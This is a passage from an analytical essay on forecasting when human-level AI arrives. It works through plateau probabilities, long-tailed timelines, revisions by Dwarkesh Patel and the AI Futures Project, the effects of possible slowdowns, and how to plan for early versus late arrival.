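The total weight on a plateau falls only to 21 percent, and the forecast for 2040 rises to 76 percent instead of 84. A ceiling on all tasks well above today's models would also remain plausible after the update, since AI would not have reached it yet.

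The AI researcher Nathan Lambert holds a view of this kind. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs. Experiments would become much easier, but he does not expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature. On this view, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is unsurprising and is only weak evidence against a plateau.

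The gap between checkable and other work is more useful evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be only about 4 times longer. If a gap that large was twice as likely under a ceiling on uncheckable tasks as under the other hypotheses, the total weight on a plateau rises back from 21 percent to about a third. However, the same post estimates that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap is not growing quickly. That is some evidence against a ceiling, though Naam's comparison at 80 percent success found a much larger gap.

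A plateau on uncheckable tasks might also be easier to get past, because AI that excels at programming and mathematics could help look for a new approach. If that help raised the yearly chance of finding one from 2 to 5 percent for this kind of plateau, the forecast would rise from 76 to 81 percent.

These updates don't contradict the compute calculation, in which each year without human-level AI raised the chance that no amount of compute is enough, because the two use different evidence. The compute calculation used only the fact that human-level AI had not arrived, while the updates use what AI has learned to do in the meantime. A forecaster needs both kinds of evidence. If capabilities stopped improving while compute kept growing, both would favour a plateau.

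### Why the timeline has a long tail

The chance of a plateau affects the later years of a timeline far more than the early years. Suppose the yearly chance of human-level AI is a constant 2 percent after a plateau and a constant 15.2 percent if the drivers suffice. The higher rate compounds to 90 percent over fourteen years.

| Weight on a plateau | Median date | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | Early 2031 | End of 2040 |
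| 10% | Autumn 2031 | 2047 |
| 30% | Summer 2033 | 2081 |
| 50% | Early 2037 | 2106 |

Raising the chance of a plateau from zero to 30 percent delays the median arrival date by about two and a half years and the 90th percentile by forty. Two forecasters can therefore give similar median dates and still disagree strongly about how likely it is that human-level AI won't arrive until the second half of the century.

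The yearly chance of human-level AI is constant within each scenario, but with a 30 percent weight on a plateau, the overall yearly chance falls from 11 percent in 2027 to 7 percent in 2036 and 3 percent in 2051. It falls because human-level AI probably arrives early if the drivers suffice, so each year without it makes a plateau more likely. If it had not arrived by the end of 2035, and there were no other evidence, the weight on a plateau would have risen to 61 percent.

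The yearly chance of reaching human-level AI would probably fall even if the drivers are enough to get there. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that AGI would come "this decade or bust", by which he meant that the probability would be lower in each later year. He expected training compute to grow more slowly after 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and the easy discoveries there would run out too. In the earlier example of a slowdown, the yearly growth of effective compute fell from 1.08 orders of magnitude to 0.45. If each order of magnitude brought the same chance of success, the yearly chance would fall by more than half.

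In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters agreed much more closely about early dates than about late ones. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

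The medians lie within 26 months of each other, but the 90th percentiles span 40 years. An Automated Coder has to do only one kind of work, which computers can often check, so a forecaster with the same doubts should presumably give human-level AI an even longer tail.

A long tail also makes evidence of delay less useful for narrowing the forecast. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow it, the AI Futures Project answered that it should on average. Signs of early arrival would probably make the group more confident, but signs of delay might make it less confident, because the same probability would then be spread over more years of slower growth.

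No single year sums up a distribution like this. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord discusses an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord thinks most people who hear "four years" would take it to mean three to five years, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

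### Patel's changes of mind

Since the 2023 essay, Patel has become more cautious and then much less cautious. His forecasts are about different milestones, so they do not form a single series.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 70 percent chance of AGI by 2040 |
| 2025, in his book *The Scaling Era* | 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040 |
| June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 of AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person |
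| December 2025 | AGI "in the next decade or two" |
| Earlier in 2026, as he later recalled | Superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away |
| November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |

The passage of time accounts for part of the drop from 70 to 60 percent. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, eighteen months without AGI lower a 70 percent forecast to 66 percent. On the Limitless Podcast, Patel based the estimate on the abilities that models still lacked and an intuition that things often take longer than expected. By June 2025 he had also spent more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. His experience was evidence about work that is hard to score. But models had by then learned to reason through reinforcement learning,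 which the Skeptic of 2023 had doubted was possible. The evidence was mixed, and a cut of a few points seems defensible.

The 60 percent is also compatible with even odds by 2032, if we treat the two milestones as roughly the same. The yearly chance would then fall from about 9 percent before 2032 to under 3 percent over the following eight years, as the total rises from 50 to 60 percent. Patel described this sharp fall as "bust".

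In December 2025, Patel defined AGI as AI that can completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but would not have automated all knowledge work. Revenue has so far grown fast enough that his revenue prediction looks cautious. His prediction about knowledge work conflicts with the view he held eleven months later.

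Patel gave two main reasons for the November revision: rapid progress in mathematics by AI and signs that it was already speeding up AI research. Besides METR's assessment, he cited figures from two companies. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most were using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures show how quickly the companies are handing work to AI, but they do not measure how much better the resulting research is.

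Others had already made Patel's argument for a fast transition. An *AI 2027* author had replied to the June 2025 essay that AI able to automate research would speed up algorithmic progress, so a discovery one would intuitively expect in 2032 might come years earlier. Greenblatt had also replied that AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. Patel accepted the argument only after models had made major discoveries in mathematics without that ability.

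That evidence justified a substantial move towards earlier dates, but it is less clear that it justified moving all the way to superintelligence by 2030. That revision depends on AI research being like mathematics, and on progress there leading to progress everywhere else. Patel answers that GPT-6 is also a narrow system, yet it does almost everything better than GPT-3. He expects automated research to compress a similar amount of progress into one year. The comparison is good evidence that broad improvement can continue, but one more improvement of that size may not be enough, because models still do not learn on the job.

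Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that many people should have updated their views months before METR's report, because the AI companies had already described their faster pace. He also worries that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat below 50 percent.

Even a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 does not require a much higher figure for 2040. Someone who gives 60 percent by the end of 2030 and 3 percent for each year after that reaches

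1 − 0.40 × 0.97^10 = 70 percent

by 2040, the same number Patel gave in 2023. The early part of the forecast has changed completely, while the chance of missing 2040 is the same.

### Errors outside the model

A mixture includes only the scenarios its author thought of, so forecasters often adjust the result for mistakes they cannot identify. In August, Halstead judged the AI Futures Model overconfident. The model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60 and 80 percent, which roughly doubled the chance of arrival after January 2035. Lifland also chose later dates than the model's, citing possible errors and a possible data bottleneck. Kokotajlo instead became slightly more confident, because three methods had given similar answers.

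Unknown errors can also make a forecast too late, as events soon showed. Lifland had moved an older model's median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and in August still considered 2030 more accurate. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a more demanding milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. The main reason for this revision was METR's estimate, which their model had not predicted either. If METR is right, simply adding years for safety would have made the forecasts worse.

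One way to avoid choosing a direction is to add another scenario to the mixture. Suppose a forecaster starts from the updated figure of 76 percent, gives a 20 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong, and considers arrival by 2040 as likely as not in that case:

0.80 × 76 + 0.20 × 50 = 71 percent

The same adjustment would raise Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's very low forecast for 2043 from 0.4 percent to about 10 percent. The 50 percent is arbitrary, but the example shows how hard it is to justify an extreme probability with a model that might be wrong.

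Past forecasts give little guidance on how large the adjustment should be. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, which found that experts' forecasts closely resembled both those of non-experts and past predictions that had failed.

### A deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project adopted its assumption of no deliberate slowdown in August, after realising that its members had been treating possible government intervention differently. The shared assumption makes their forecasts easier to compare, but it also means the forecasts describe what could happen rather than what will happen. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists confusing the two among 14 common mistakes.

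To predict actual events, a forecaster has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Take the illustrative mixture with a 30 percent weight on a plateau and constant yearly chances, and suppose governments stop all progress from 2028 through 2032.

| | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 36% | 70% |
| Five-year pause from 2028 | 11% | 59% |
| 25% chance of such a pause | 30% | 68% |

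A pause affects a 2030 forecast much more than a 2040 forecast, because progress has time to resume before 2040. A slowdown would have to be likely and last many years to lower the 2040 figure by much. A partial slowdown that only reduced the growth of computing would have even less effect.

The chance of a slowdown also depends on how close human-level AI appears to be. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If warnings like this persuade governments, a slowdown is most likely in the scenarios where AI would otherwise arrive soonest.

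Forecasts can also have the opposite effect. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the whole industry planned around. A confident forecast of early AGI may attract investment that helps bring it about.

### Planning for early and late arrival

When a forecast is spread over many years, a plan that works for only one date has a large chance of failing. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reads it, gives a 28 percent chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

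Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much to justify a narrow range. Disagreement alone does not show that every view deserves equal weight, and some forecasters have better recent records than others. But the arguments about uncheckable work remain unsettled, which is enough reason for a long tail.

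Ord recommends that society do more to prepare for early arrival, because that is when it would be least ready. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as books, new research fields and organisations. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. In the illustrative mixture, the chance of human-level AI within five years is 42 percent, so the project would keep 58 percent. To match a project with an immediate effect, it would have to be about 1.7 times as valuable if completed in time. Some long projects easily meet that standard. Ord also notes that few people work on AI safety now compared with the number likely to do so later, which favours acting early.

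Preparing too late or too early for human-level AI could do harm. Sarma and colleagues describe how dangerous capabilities could arrive before any safeguards, but also how premature regulation could favour large companies and discourage useful research. They recommend starting with measures that are useful under any timeline, such as government expertise and the ability to test AI systems. Security policy should respond to what AI can do, even before people use it widely. Policy on jobs can wait for visible effects on employment, but governments need to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining in advance, because setting them up takes years.

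The review also suggests that planners should reconsider a long timeline if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research. If Redwood Research's estimate is right, the best models already meet the software standard on projects that are easy to check. That is little evidence of whether they could manage a project whose success is hard to judge, so a planner worried about a plateau would need to specify the kind of work as well as its length. Sarma and colleagues also warn against making responses automatic, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without causing a major change in policy.

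People with very different forecasts can still agree on what to do. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, yet in their November debate with Patel both said that civilisation needs a workable plan. Mowshowitz proposes that such a plan should not assume there is more time than 2027 allows, and should include a fallback in case nothing decisive happens that year.
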